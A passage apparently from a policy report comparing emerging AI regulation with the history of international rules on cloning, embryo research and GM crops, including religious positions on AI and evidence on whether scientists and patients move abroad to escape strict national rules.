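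China and some American states have also taken similar approaches to AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. Since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. New York has comparable rules. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours, and having a human take over the conversation if someone threatened suicide. These rules do not clearly reflect the large differences that people often suppose exist between Chinese and American moral cultures.

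Moral judgements seem to become part of AI law most easily when they concern a specific use that has an identifiable victim and few respectable defenders. Frontier AI is a harder case because the models that worry people also help them with their work.

### What religious leaders ask for

Pope Leo XIV has made the most prominent religious case for regulating AI. In May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He asks governments to put data and technology under public oversight so that profit is not the only guide. He also asks pardon for the Church's part in the slave trade and warns that digital industries could create new forms of slavery. To prevent this, he calls for transparent supply chains, ethical checks by companies and cooperation among digital platforms.

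A secular human rights lawyer could support most of the policies the encyclical requests without accepting its theology. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely follows existing international law and principles of corporate responsibility.

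Leo was more specific about institutions in October, when he told researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles for AI were already known and that the "most urgent" task was to find international institutions to apply them (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people harmed. He also said that machines are tools and should not have legal status, a position on personhood he shares with the Utah legislature.

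American evangelicals have been less united, and their disagreements are mostly political. Richardson's paper describes a May 2025 letter in which evangelical leaders asked Trump to support the rapid development of useful AI but to oppose autonomous machines that nobody could control. A coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals urged Senate leaders to resist federal overreach. *A Future for the Family*, a statement by conservative Christians published in the magazine First Things, also criticised efforts to override state laws. The Senate's 99–1 vote matched what these groups wanted, but many others wanted the same result, so the groups' influence is hard to identify.

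The positions of other religions overlap a good deal:

- Jewish writers start from the belief that God created humans in his own image, and ask for protection of human agency and of children. David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Judaism and technology, expects communal practice to contribute more than theology. Jewish communities already have long experience of limiting technology on the Sabbath.
- The Muslim scholar Yaqub Chaudhary wants people to keep a right to refuse AI, both as individuals and as communities. Mayssoun Olabi, a journalist, thinks that how people use AI matters more than whether it is permissible in itself, but she warns against relying on it for religious rulings.
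- The Hindu entry relies on the declaration from India's 2026 AI summit, which called for wide access to AI and for growth that serves the public good.
- Buddhists often worry about AI's effects on attention, especially in children. Some in Asia welcome robot monks, while Western Buddhists tend to stress climate and existential risks.

Religious positions on AI differ much less than those on embryos. Catholic, Jewish and Muslim authorities disagreed about embryo research because their doctrines place full moral status at different points in development. None of the positions Richardson describes gives present-day AI a comparable status, so there is no similar threshold to dispute. A doctrinal dispute could still develop if believers came to disagree about whether a machine can be conscious. Many Buddhists doubt that it can.

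The agreement is probably real, but the paper overstates the evidence for it. Several entries rely on one or two people, and a government's summit declaration is not Hindu doctrine. The Shinto entry draws on Audrey Tang, a technologist and former minister in Taiwan. One of the three lead writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gives grants to religious groups and co-sponsored the Vatican meeting in October. People who accept invitations to write a joint statement are also more likely to agree than those who decline.

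Governments can easily ignore even broad religious agreement. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in", as Christian (2026) reported in *Experts*. Only 12 of the 38 countries in an alliance supported by the US State Department signed its statement on AI and religious freedom, and the United States did not sign. Churches also lack the institutional access in AI policy that helped them influence embryo research.

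### Do attitudes act late?

A defender of the moral explanation could say that December 2026 is too early to judge it. Europe halted approvals of GM crops almost a decade after its 1990 directive, so a 1994 comparison of GM laws would have missed the effect of public hostility. Similarly, today's AI laws might reflect the decisions of officials, and public attitudes might only affect later laws.

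The objection is a good reason to treat the table as provisional. But shoppers turned against GM food within about three years of its arrival, and people have had ChatGPT for four. The delay also differs by country, since American opponents of GM food got little more than a labelling law in three decades. If attitudes can take ten years to influence the law in one place and more than thirty in another, almost any result fits the theory. To be useful, the theory would have to specify when attitudes should affect the law, or what will provoke the public.

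Data centres may give American opponents of AI a specific target, as supermarkets and crop approvals did for European campaigners. A company needs land, power and usually permission from local officials to build one, whereas it can offer a chatbot in places where it has no premises.

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Communities with strong opposition were more likely to hold a vote, so the results overstate how hostile the average American is to data centres. But they show that opponents can organise and win, and enough such defeats could slow the growth of frontier AI even if Congress does nothing.

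Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which even daily chatbot users can object to. Amsterdam paused the building of new data centres in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, because they were using too much land and power. The American votes are therefore better evidence of local economic and environmental interests than of moral intuitions about AI. Researchers could help separate the two by surveying people in the same towns about whether they would accept a data centre that stored photographs instead of running AI models.

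## Why international rules on biotechnology failed or held

Governments can agree that a practice is wrong and still fail to ban it together. Between 2001 and 2005, almost every country in the United Nations opposed cloning to produce a child, yet the UN gave up on a treaty against it. The 14-day limit on embryo research, which many people reject in principle, spread from country to country without a treaty.

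### How the UN lost a treaty on cloning

To clone a person, scientists would replace the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of one of that person's body cells. The egg could then develop into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Both kinds begin the same way, so it is hard to regulate one without raising the question of the other.

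France and Germany asked the UN in August 2001 for a treaty against reproductive cloning only, and planned to discuss research cloning later. Wurst (2002), in *Cloning*, quoted the reasoning of Christian Much, the head of the German delegation: "You should not hold one good idea hostage to a second good idea." Mantell reported that the two countries were responding to Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had announced he intended to clone a baby.

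In November 2001 the UN's legal committee, on which every member state sits, agreed without a vote to start work on a treaty against reproductive cloning. By October 2002 the chairman of the talks had reported that all speakers opposed it, according to the United Nations. But the United States, Spain, Costa Rica and the Holy See (which can speak at the UN but not vote) wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research too. They argued that once laboratories could legally clone embryos, it would be hard to stop someone from placing one in a womb. They also thought that banning only reproductive cloning would look like approval of creating embryos in order to destroy them.

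Liechtenstein's delegate answered the moral argument well by saying that a narrow treaty would discourage unethical behaviour in every country without encouraging it in any, because each government could still pass a stricter law. Norway's government opposed both kinds of cloning but supported starting with the narrow treaty because it feared that demanding a wider one would delay any agreement.

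The table lists the main decisions that followed, mostly from the record in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Postpone the talks for a year | By consensus |
| 6 November 2003 | Legal committee postpones them for two more years | 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions |
| 9 December 2003 | General Assembly shortens the delay to one year | No vote |
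| 19 November 2004 | Legal committee gives up on a treaty and turns to a declaration | No vote |
| 18 February 2005 | Legal committee approves the declaration | 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly adopts it | 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions |

Although the November 2002 outcome was reached by consensus, it was a defeat for France and Germany. Preston (2002) reported in *U.S., Pushing for Broader Ban, Blocks U.N. Anti-Cloning Move* that the United States and 36 other countries had blocked their anti-cloning proposal. The outcome "leaves the field wide open" to people trying to clone a baby, Much complained. American diplomats called it an important victory.

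By autumn 2003 there were two rival proposals, neither sponsored by France or Germany. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries proposed a total ban. Belgium, Britain, China and 11 others proposed a ban on reproductive cloning that would let each country choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate other forms of cloning. The German parliament had voted for a total ban, and Stafford's *German cloning clash* described complaints that the country's foreign ministry was ignoring the vote.

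Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the choice. The motion passed, but it would have failed if one country had voted no instead of yes. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a campaign group's history of the talks, suggests that supporters of a total ban had enough votes to open negotiations on one. Opening negotiations would probably have done them little good, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the countries most likely to clone embryos for research, such as Britain, China and Singapore, would have stayed out.

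The United Nations' 2005 declaration on human cloning calls on countries to ban all human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". This wording was so vague that governments could interpret it in opposite ways. *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records that Russia supported the text but hoped countries would allow research cloning. Britain and China voted against it because others could interpret it as a total ban. Britain and Japan also said the declaration would not change their policies.

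A country's own law was a poor predictor of its vote. Canada and Norway banned both kinds of cloning but voted no. The United States voted yes, although its own law was weaker than the ban it had sought, as The Washington Times (2003) pointed out. Religion was not a much better predictor. Italy, Poland and the Philippines voted yes, but Belgium, Brazil and Luxembourg, which also had Catholic majorities, voted no. Spain sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration in 2005, after a Socialist government replaced a conservative one.

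### How issue linkage blocked the narrow ban

When each side cares more about a different issue, negotiators can link the issues and trade concessions. In the EU's dispute over stem cell funding, ministers could also divide the money. Neither was possible on cloning. Opponents of research cloning thought it wrong to destroy any embryo, so they could not accept a partial ban, and the negotiations included no other issue on which to trade concessions.

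Whether a deal was possible depended on how governments ranked three outcomes: a narrow treaty, a total ban and no treaty. Britain preferred a narrow treaty to none, and no treaty to a total ban. Norway most wanted a total ban but also preferred a narrow treaty to none, so both countries would have gained from a narrow treaty. The United States behaved as if it preferred no treaty to a narrow one. This may have been its real preference, or it may have been bluffing to get others to accept a total ban rather than end up with no treaty.

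Countries could therefore agree that reproductive cloning was wrong without agreeing on a treaty. France and Germany could still have gone ahead without the Americans by signing a treaty with the other sponsors of their proposal. In October 2002, Much said that it had 50 sponsors. But France and Germany wanted a treaty that covered the whole world, because a doctor like Antinori needed only one country without a law against cloning. Their demand for universal agreement gave the objectors a veto.

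UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, tried again to establish international rules on human cloning. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, followed the attempt through official records and meetings she attended. A working group of UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. Germany and Brazil now thought a treaty premature, and one committee member asked why they had thought it timely in 2001 but no longer did. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011. Government representatives were more favourable in 2015, but nothing practical followed.

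### The Oviedo Convention

Europe had already agreed on a narrow cloning ban in 1998, as an addition to the Oviedo Convention, a broader treaty on medicine and human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, had opened the convention for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997.

Article 18 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997) requires countries that allow research on embryos in the laboratory to ensure "adequate protection" of them, and it bans creating human embryos for research. The treaty doesn't define adequate protection. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), the article leaves open whether countries should allow embryo research. The drafters also could not agree whether "everyone", whose rights the convention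 guarantees, includes embryos, so they left the definition to national law.

The convention therefore left the hardest question open, but Britain and Germany still refused to sign. Britain had allowed scientists to create embryos for research since 1990, which Article 18 prohibits. Through a form of issue linkage, the Council of Europe's rules also kept Britain out of the cloning ban. Baroness Hayman, a government minister, told the House of Lords that Britain fully supported the ban but could not sign it without first signing the main convention (UK Parliament, 1999).

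Germany thought the convention too lax. Starck (2006), in *Embryonic Stem Cell Research according to German and European Law*, reports its objection that the convention protects embryos too little. But the main public complaint, according to a 1997 document from the Bundestag, the German parliament, was about research on people who cannot consent and will not benefit from it, such as some patients with dementia. The convention allows this only if the risk and burden are minimal, but many people did not want to allow it at all, given what German doctors had done under the Nazis. Most German ethicists and lawyers think the broader attack on the convention was mistaken, according to DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*.

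Neither country strictly needed to stay out. The convention lets its members give people more protection than it requires, so Germany could have joined and kept its stricter laws. It also lets a country exempt itself from a particular rule that conflicts with a law already in force. Denmark, Norway and Croatia used this option so that a child could donate bone marrow to a parent. Britain could have tried to exempt its laws on embryos in the same way, but an exemption covers only existing law, so joining would have been risky because Britain might have wanted to loosen its rules later.

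The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 countries that had ratified the convention by November 2025 and six more that had only signed it. Of the seven European countries whose embryo laws Martani and Eichinger compared, only France had ratified it. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had not, nor had Britain, Belgium and Sweden, which all let scientists create embryos for research. The convention has therefore done little to bring the seven countries' laws closer together.

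The cloning ban did somewhat better, partly because its drafters again left a difficult definition open. It prohibits creating a "human being" genetically identical to another, but leaves the definition of that term to national law. The Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean someone who had been born. Laurance reported that 19 countries signed the ban on the first day. Langlois reported that 23 had ratified it by 2017, about half the Council of Europe's members.

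Countries that haven't signed the convention may still follow similar rules. The convention forbids heritable changes to the human genome, and two non-signatories, Britain and Germany, ban such changes under their own laws, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes. If the two countries had signed, a researcher might easily have credited the convention with laws they would have passed anyway.

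### Four attempts to settle the dispute over GM crops

Governments made four main attempts to set or enforce common rules on GM crops. The dispute between the United States and Europe began over domestic approvals in the 1990s, but exports soon made it international.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments completed in January 2000, covers living GM organisms that cross borders. An exporter must get the importing country's consent before first sending it GM seed for planting. Grain for food or animal feed faces lighter rules, including a notice that a shipment "may contain" GM organisms. These rules were a concession to the United States and five other exporting countries, whose objections had helped prevent agreement in an earlier round of talks. An importing country can refuse either seed or grain even when scientists are uncertain about the harm.

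More than 170 parties have joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not. Many developing countries wrote their first biosafety laws with the protocol's help. Members still made different decisions about genetically modified crops. Brazil became the world's second-largest grower after joining, while other members grow none.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can authorise trade penalties against members that break its rules. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU's halt to approvals of genetically modified (GM) products between 1999 and 2003 had caused "undue delay". It also ruled against nine bans by individual European governments, because the governments had not based the bans on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether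 Europe could require approval before sale.

The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004, so the ruling changed less than the exporters had hoped. Several governments kept their bans, and France and Germany introduced new ones on MON 810, a GM maize, in 2008 and 2009. The EU later settled with Canada and Argentina by promising regular talks. The WTO could rule that governments' scientific reasons were inadequate, but this did not make voters want the crops.

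The dispute over labels took place in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that writes food standards. Its standards are voluntary, but a country that follows one is safer from a challenge at the WTO. The American government wanted special labels only where a GM food differed from the ordinary version, while European governments wanted to be able to label food based on how it was made. Codex normally works by consensus, and its members argued about the labels for around two decades.

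In 2011 Codex adopted a short text that listed its existing advice on labelling and acknowledged that countries took different approaches. Consumer groups welcomed it because it gave countries with compulsory labels some protection at the WTO. But neither side had to change its rules, and the later American labelling law came from the fight over Vermont's law, not from Codex. By contrast, Codex had taken only about four years to agree on how to assess the safety of GM foods, in guidelines it adopted in 2003. Governments could use the same tests and still make different decisions about which foods to allow on sale or label.

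Mexico's dispute with the United States had a clearer result, at least for imports. In February 2023 Mexico banned GM maize in tortillas and dough and ordered officials to phase it out in other food and in animal feed. Its government argued that Mexicans eat far more maize than the people in most safety studies, and that GM varieties threatened the country's native ones. The United States challenged the measures under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, and in December 2024 a panel ruled that Mexico had not based them on an adequate risk assessment.

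Mexico cancelled the import restrictions, which cost Americans money, in February 2025 because of the trade ruling. American farmers could keep selling it billions of dollars' worth of maize a year, mostly for animal feed. The following month, Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM maize and to describe maize as part of the national identity. Courts had already blocked planting for more than a decade, but the amendment gave more protection to the part of the policy with the most cultural importance, which the ruling had not changed.

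### Do the largest markets decide?

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner explains such results by market size. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that common rules work when the governments with the largest markets, mainly the United States and the EU, agree on them. Each government compares the gains from a common rule with the cost of changing its own. If both gain, smaller countries usually follow because they need the customers. If the two disagree, each tries to recruit allies, leading to what Drezner calls rival standards. GM food is one of his main examples.

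The theory explains the GM disputes well. Codex could not settle the labelling question while the United States and the European Union disagreed, and the WTO ruling did not force Europe to adopt American rules. The large markets did influence smaller countries. Zambia refused American GM maize as food aid during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it worried that GM seed would spread and reduce its exports to Europe. Mexico, which sells most of its exports to the United States, lifted its import restrictions within two months of losing its case.

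Moral attitudes can still matter under Drezner's theory, which explains what happens when large markets disagree but not why they disagree. Accepting GM food would have hurt European governments politically because their voters and supermarkets opposed it. If Europeans disliked the food for moral reasons, those reasons would have affected world trade because the European market was large. A small country with equally strong feelings would have had much less influence.

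Cloning fits Drezner's theory less well. He could have correctly predicted that the talks would fail once the United States opposed most of the large European countries. But nobody was selling cloned babies, so no government had a reason to adopt another's rules to gain access to customers. The United States would also have given up almost nothing by accepting the narrow treaty, since its government already wanted to ban reproductive cloning. The burden of changing its rules therefore can't explain why it opposed the treaty, but moral objections to destroying embryos can.

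The 14-day rule is a bigger problem for the theory. The United States has never put it into federal law, and Germany bans the research it would regulate. The rule spread anyway, because scientists and legislators found it useful and did not need a large country's permission to adopt it. Market size seems to be a good guide to rules on goods that cross borders but a poor one for rules on laboratory research.

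### Letting countries refuse GM crops

In the EU, an approval to grow a GM crop applied in every member state. Governments that didn't want the crop voted against approval or banned it afterwards. To justify a ban they had to present new evidence of a risk, and the EU's food safety authority repeatedly found their evidence inadequate.

An EU directive passed in March 2015 let governments refuse cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons such as land use, farming policy or economic effects, without claiming that the crop was dangerous. A government first asked the company to exclude the government's territory from the approval. If the company refused, the government could impose a ban. By the October deadline for crops already approved or under review, 17 of the 28 member states had asked to exclude their whole territory, as had Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The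 companies did not contest the requests.

Most of these places grew no GM crops, so little changed in the fields. Spain, which did not opt out, grew more than 100,000 hectares of GM maize that year. Slovakia did not opt out either, although it later sued over the EU's looser rules for gene-edited plants. The European Commission had hoped that governments which could refuse a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else, but they continued to block it. MON 810 remained the only GM crop that EU farmers could grow.

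The same solution was harder to apply to food. In April 2015 the Commission proposed that governments should also be able to refuse GM food and animal feed after the EU had approved it. The European Parliament rejected this by 577 votes to 75, partly because it would have required barriers inside the EU's single market. Unlike a maize field, animal feed can cross several borders, so a national exception for it would affect farmers and traders elsewhere.

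### One definition of an embryo for every patent

The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite approach in 2011, when it gave all member states a single definition of a human embryo for patent law. The case concerned Oliver Brüstle, the researcher whose request for public money had helped start Germany's debate on imported stem cells. He held a German patent on immature nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells, and he hoped the nerve cells would treat Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace challenged the patent under a 1998 EU directive that forbids patents on the use of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes.

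The directive didn't define an embryo, so the court set one definition for every country instead of letting each use its own, as the Oviedo Convention does with "everyone". It decided that different definitions would distort the single market, because an inventor might get a patent in one country and not in another. Its definition was broad and included a human egg from fertilisation, as well as an unfertilised egg that scientists had made to divide.

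The court also barred patents on inventions that required destroying an embryo, even if the destruction had happened long before and the patent application did not mention it. American officials, by contrast, had treated stem cells as separate from the embryo destruction that produced them when they funded research on existing cell lines. British and Swedish law let scientists destroy embryos for research, but patent offices there now had to treat inventions that depended on such destruction as immoral.

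The judgment left governments free to allow and fund the research, and Britain and Sweden continued to do both. Its effect on patents also narrowed. In 2012 Germany's highest civil court upheld a limited version of Brüstle's patent, covering cells that scientists could obtain without destroying embryos. In 2014 the Court of Justice decided that an unfertilised egg is not an embryo if it cannot develop into a human being. Countries obeyed a strict common standard without having to change the laws that mattered most to their scientists.

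### What separated the rules that held from those that failed

The rules that governments agreed on or tolerated tended to cover a narrow subject and allow national exceptions. Failed attempts usually addressed a broader question and often required everyone's consent.

| Rule | What countries had to agree on | What they could decide for themselves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day rule | When an experiment must stop | Whether to allow the research | Spread without a treaty |
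| European cloning ban | Nobody may clone a human being | What counts as a human being | In force in about half the member states |
| Codex safety guidelines | How to test GM food | Whether to approve it | Agreed in about four years |
| EU opt-outs on GM crops | How a country may refuse | Whether to grow the crop | 17 countries refused |
| UN total ban on cloning | Research cloning is wrong | Almost nothing | No treaty |
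| Codex labelling | When shoppers need to know how food was made | Nothing, until members gave up on a common rule | About two decades of deadlock |

It also helps if outsiders can check whether a rule has been followed, as they can with the 14-day limit on embryo research but not with a requirement to give embryos "adequate protection". Vague wording can make a treaty easier to sign, as it did for the Oviedo Convention, but it leaves each country free to continue as before. Even vague wording did not secure agreement on the UN declaration, because governments on both sides suspected that others would use it against them.

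Rules that require little are easier to keep, so the successes in the table may reflect how little was required more than good design. The 14-day rule barely restricted scientists at first, and the opt-outs mostly let countries keep out crops that their farmers weren't growing anyway. It would be fairer to judge a rule by whether it holds once it becomes burdensome. Few of these rules have been tested that way, though the 14-day rule has and has held so far.

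The original Franco-German proposal is the clearest exception to the pattern. It was narrow, left research cloning to national law and had almost universal moral support, but it failed because other governments could widen the subject before the negotiations began. The need for consensus contributed to the failure by letting a group with a broader aim hold up a narrower agreement. Consensus does not always prevent agreement, since Codex used it successfully for safety tests.

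The Brüstle ruling is the opposite kind of exception, because it imposed a contested moral definition on countries that disagreed with it, and they complied. They had accepted the court's authority long before the case arose, and leaving the EU over stem cell patents would have done them far more harm than complying. The UN had no court that could have imposed a definition of human life on Britain and the United States, and neither country was likely to join a cloning treaty that created such a court.

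## Regulatory arbitrage: who moves when national rules differ

Patients often go abroad, for example to clinics in Spain, for treatments that their own country forbids. Scientists seldom move because of such bans, and AI companies have mostly responded to strict rules by delaying product launches in some markets. So far, regulatory arbitrage seems to have caused less loss of talent and industry than opponents of strict rules tend to predict.

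### Three conditions for moving

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, argue that a technological breakthrough speeds up regulatory arbitrage under three conditions. The technology must offer high returns, in money or prestige, so that researchers and companies want to get ahead of their rivals. National rules must differ enough to make a move worthwhile. And people must be free to move. After the Second World War, travel controls made it hard for American scientists who knew how to build nuclear weapons to take advantage of looser rules elsewhere.

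Gene editing seemed to meet all three conditions after 2012, when scientists introduced CRISPR, a cheaper and more accurate method. By 2019, designing a template for an edit cost about $65 with CRISPR and $1,000 with rival methods. Some countries banned heritable changes to embryos, while others had only guidelines. Biologists could also find work in many countries.

### Germany's 31 missing researchers

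O'Brien-Udry and Pratt combined three surveys of national rules on gene editing into one score for each of 39 countries, from −2.1 for the loosest to 3.3 for the strictest. They traced researchers through about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering published from 2002 to 2021. If someone published from a Japanese institution and then from a British one, that counted as a move. This gave them 262,377 employment records, 27% of which were moves to another country.

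The main result compares researchers' moves between countries before and after CRISPR appeared. For each pair of countries, one extra point of strictness in the destination, relative to the country of origin, was associated with about 0.034 fewer moves a year than the pre-CRISPR pattern would imply. That is about one fewer researcher every 29 years, so the effect matters only when added up across many countries.

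By their estimate, Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 researchers this way between 2012 and 2019. They don't show the calculation, but the figure follows if Germany scores about three points above the average country. Germany's exchange with each of the 38 other countries would then be worse by about 0.1 researchers a year (0.034 × 3). Over eight years that gives:

0.034 × 3 × 38 × 8 ≈ 31

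Four researchers a year is a small loss. In 2005 alone, 12 gene researchers moved from Japan to Britain and ten went the other way. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the usual margin of error runs from about one researcher to about 60.

"Lost" is a strong word for Germany's 31, who may be people it would have gained if the earlier pattern had continued, rather than people who left. Before 2012 researchers had, if anything, tended slightly towards stricter countries, by 0.038 moves per point, though this figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The change after CRISPR almost exactly cancels that tendency, leaving hardly any relationship between strict rules and where researchers went.

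The study could still understate the effect on the scientists whom the rules restrict most, because the score largely concerns human embryos and medicine, while the sample probably includes many people who edit plants or mice. A comparison group of mental health researchers showed no similar change after 2012, which makes it less likely that permissive countries had become more attractive to scientists in general.

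Commercial activity seems to have responded more. After 2012, each extra point of strictness was associated with about 180 fewer patent applications and, on weak evidence, about one fewer clinical trial of gene therapy a year. But a company can file a patent in another country without moving anyone there. China, which counts as permissive in the study, was also expanding its patenting in many fields, and the statistical controls may not have fully accounted for that growth.

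### American stem cell scientists mostly stayed

President Bush's 2001 limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research allows a more direct test, because it affected one field from a known date. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. It compared the American and foreign totals with those for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that method in 1998, and the limit did not affect it.

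American output fell 35–40% below what this comparison predicted. The gap was largest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59%, then shrank to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, American output was no longer distinguishable from the predicted level.

Scientists recovered mainly by finding other money and other partners. Starting in 2004, the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions lagged. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. An American could contribute to work in a permissive country without living there.

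The timing doesn't quite fit this account. Output had already fallen in 2001, but Bush announced the limit only that August, and papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had discouraged researchers before the policy existed. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. Some scientists had probably switched to animal or adult cells, which was much easier than moving to another country.

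Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists and 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among laboratory leaders, 34% of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more likely to expect a move than those elsewhere. But when Levine asked what would matter most in choosing a new post, 37% of laboratory leaders named potential collaborators and only 15% named state funding.

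California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes another of Levine's articles, which found that stem cell laboratory leaders were 5.3 times as likely as those in other fields to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year. The offers are weak evidence of an exodus, because not everyone who receives an offer moves, and a fashionable field attracts offers whatever the rules. About 34% of all the offers that stem cell scientists reported were for jobs in California, where voters had just approved $3 billion for the research, so many could escape the federal limit without leaving the country.

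Some scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen moved from the University of California at San Francisco to Britain in 2001, citing political uncertainty about his research. But the addresses scientists gave in their papers show only a brief rise in moves abroad, around 2003, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Personal ties also limited where scientists would go. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that permissive rules made a country more attractive, but that China appealed mostly to scientists of Chinese origin.

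### Patients travel much more

In 2010 Françoise Shenfield and colleagues published a survey of patients from abroad at 46 fertility clinics in Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland. They collected 1,230 questionnaires and estimated that at least 11,000 to 14,000 patients a year were crossing European borders for treatment. Nearly a third of the patients in the survey came from Italy, which then banned the use of donated eggs and sperm. In the survey, 80% of the Germans, 71% of the Italians and 65% of the French gave legal restrictions at home as a reason for travelling.

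That is a rough estimate from clinics that agreed to take part, but even half as many patients would far exceed the number of scientists who moved. Far more people want children than work on gene editing, and a patient needs only a clinic and a few days away, whereas a scientist needs a new job, a laboratory and often a new school for their children.

Some people travel because of delays or restrictions at home rather than an outright ban. Civio's *Spain, Czechia, Denmark and Belgium are the meccas of reproductive tourism* (2021) describes a French woman who went to Spain because the wait at home might have taken her past France's age limit of 45. A Hungarian woman went to Slovakia because Hungary allowed egg donation only from a relative, and none of hers could donate.

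A change in French law gives better evidence that legal restrictions cause some of this travel. Until 2021, France refused fertility treatment to single women and lesbian couples, and many of them took the train to Belgium. Fewer French patients came after the law changed, according to the bioethicist Guido Pennings in The Brussels Times' *Baby boom*, though he had no firm total.

Pennings has long argued that such travel works as a safety valve. Patients who badly want a forbidden treatment can get it abroad, so they have less reason to fight the law at home. Arbitrage may therefore help national differences last instead of pushing every country towards the loosest rules. However, people who can't afford the journey are still subject to the ban.

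Doctors sometimes travel to meet patients. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite cases in which US-based teams took genetic work on embryos to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law. The Ukrainian clinic later attracted patients from Israel, Spain and the United States. The doctors didn't have to emigrate, so their trips would not show up in a study of where scientists are employed.

### Scandals cross borders too

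A permissive country can affect a strict one even if nobody moves. In July 2020 O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tested whether scandals abroad cause a backlash at home. They gave 1,075 Americans a short description of gene editing. Some also read an invented news report that scientists had altered the DNA of a group of babies to reduce their risk of cancer, and that the long-term effects were unclear. The researchers randomly varied whether the report placed the scandal in the United States, Britain or China.

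Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about American policy and science from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each scandal changed average agreement, compared with people who read no report.

| Statement | American scandal | British scandal | Chinese scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-editing research needs stricter regulation | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Patients should have access to gene-editing treatments | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
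| The government should fund the research | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| Most scientists work safely and responsibly | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.45 |

Foreign scandals reduced support for research funding about as much as the domestic one did. The Chinese scandal had the largest effect, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. None of the scandals made people want stricter regulation. Many already wanted it before reading anything, so their ratings may have had little room to rise.

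The experiment probably overstates how much a foreign scandal affects opinion in ordinary life. Participants had to read about the scandal and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, whereas most people skim foreign news and forget it. The half-point fall on a ten-point scale is also modest, although it could matter where opinion is closely divided.

Hwang Woo-suk became a national celebrity in South Korea after he claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. In late 2005, reports emerged that he had fabricated results and pressured junior women in his laboratory to donate eggs. The scandal led the government to tighten its rules on egg donation, and the national bioethics commission did not consider approving similar research for four years.

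Korean scientists then took some of the work abroad. One group made cloned embryos in Los Angeles with eggs from American donors, and another worked on repairing embryos' genes in Oregon. These are among the better-documented cases of regulatory arbitrage in science, though the researchers moved particular projects and did not all emigrate. Hwang had told The New York Times in 2004 that he would move to a country such as Singapore or China if Korea banned his research, but Korea allowed him to continue.

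The effects of Hwang's fraud in other countries are harder to see. In July 2006, months after the scandal, the US Senate passed the first of the stem cell funding bills that Bush vetoed. Views on abortion and hopes for cures had already shaped American opinion on stem cell research, which may have made it less sensitive to a foreign fraud.

### Gene-edited babies

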